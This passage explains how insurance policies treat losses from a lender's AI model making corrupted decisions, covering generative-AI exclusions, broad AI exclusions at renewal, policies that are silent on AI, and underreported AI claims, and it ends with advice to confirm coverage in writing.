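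Even insurance that explicitly covers AI losses may pay little. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that pays only $500,000 for an AI claim, which is less than the lender loses from corrupted decisions in two weeks.

#### Exclusions and silence

The best-known AI exclusions would make little difference to the lender. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. According to Fenwick, a law firm, the wording applies to bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury. The lender's model isn't generative, and a bad loan doesn't fall into any of those categories. Insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the wording, according to a lawyer quoted in Insurance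 Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

Broader exclusions are a greater concern. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed one for almost any use of AI, and Leung and colleagues list it as applying to directors' liability and to errors and omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. Jeziorski (2026) writes in *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* that insurers are also adding sweeping AI exclusions when companies renew their cyber policies, so the lender should check each renewal, even if last year's policy didn't mention AI.

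In a September 2026 study summarised in Hinton's *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026), RAND found that the largest group of insurers neither covers nor excludes AI losses explicitly. A policyholder may still be able to claim, but a dispute is more likely. AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM acknowledged this uncertainty in a report the same month. The report lists four ways to suffer an AI loss, including a defective AI output that harms third parties, but Hinton points out that it doesn't identify which policy would pay for each.

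Past claims offer little guidance on how such disputes end. The insurer Allianz reported in November that companies often underreport AI losses and that many of these losses appear under cyber, directors' or product liability insurance (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). Before renewing its policy, the lender can show its insurer the five costs in its estimate and ask it to confirm in writing which ones the policy would cover if an intruder changed the lender's records without stealing them or causing an outage.
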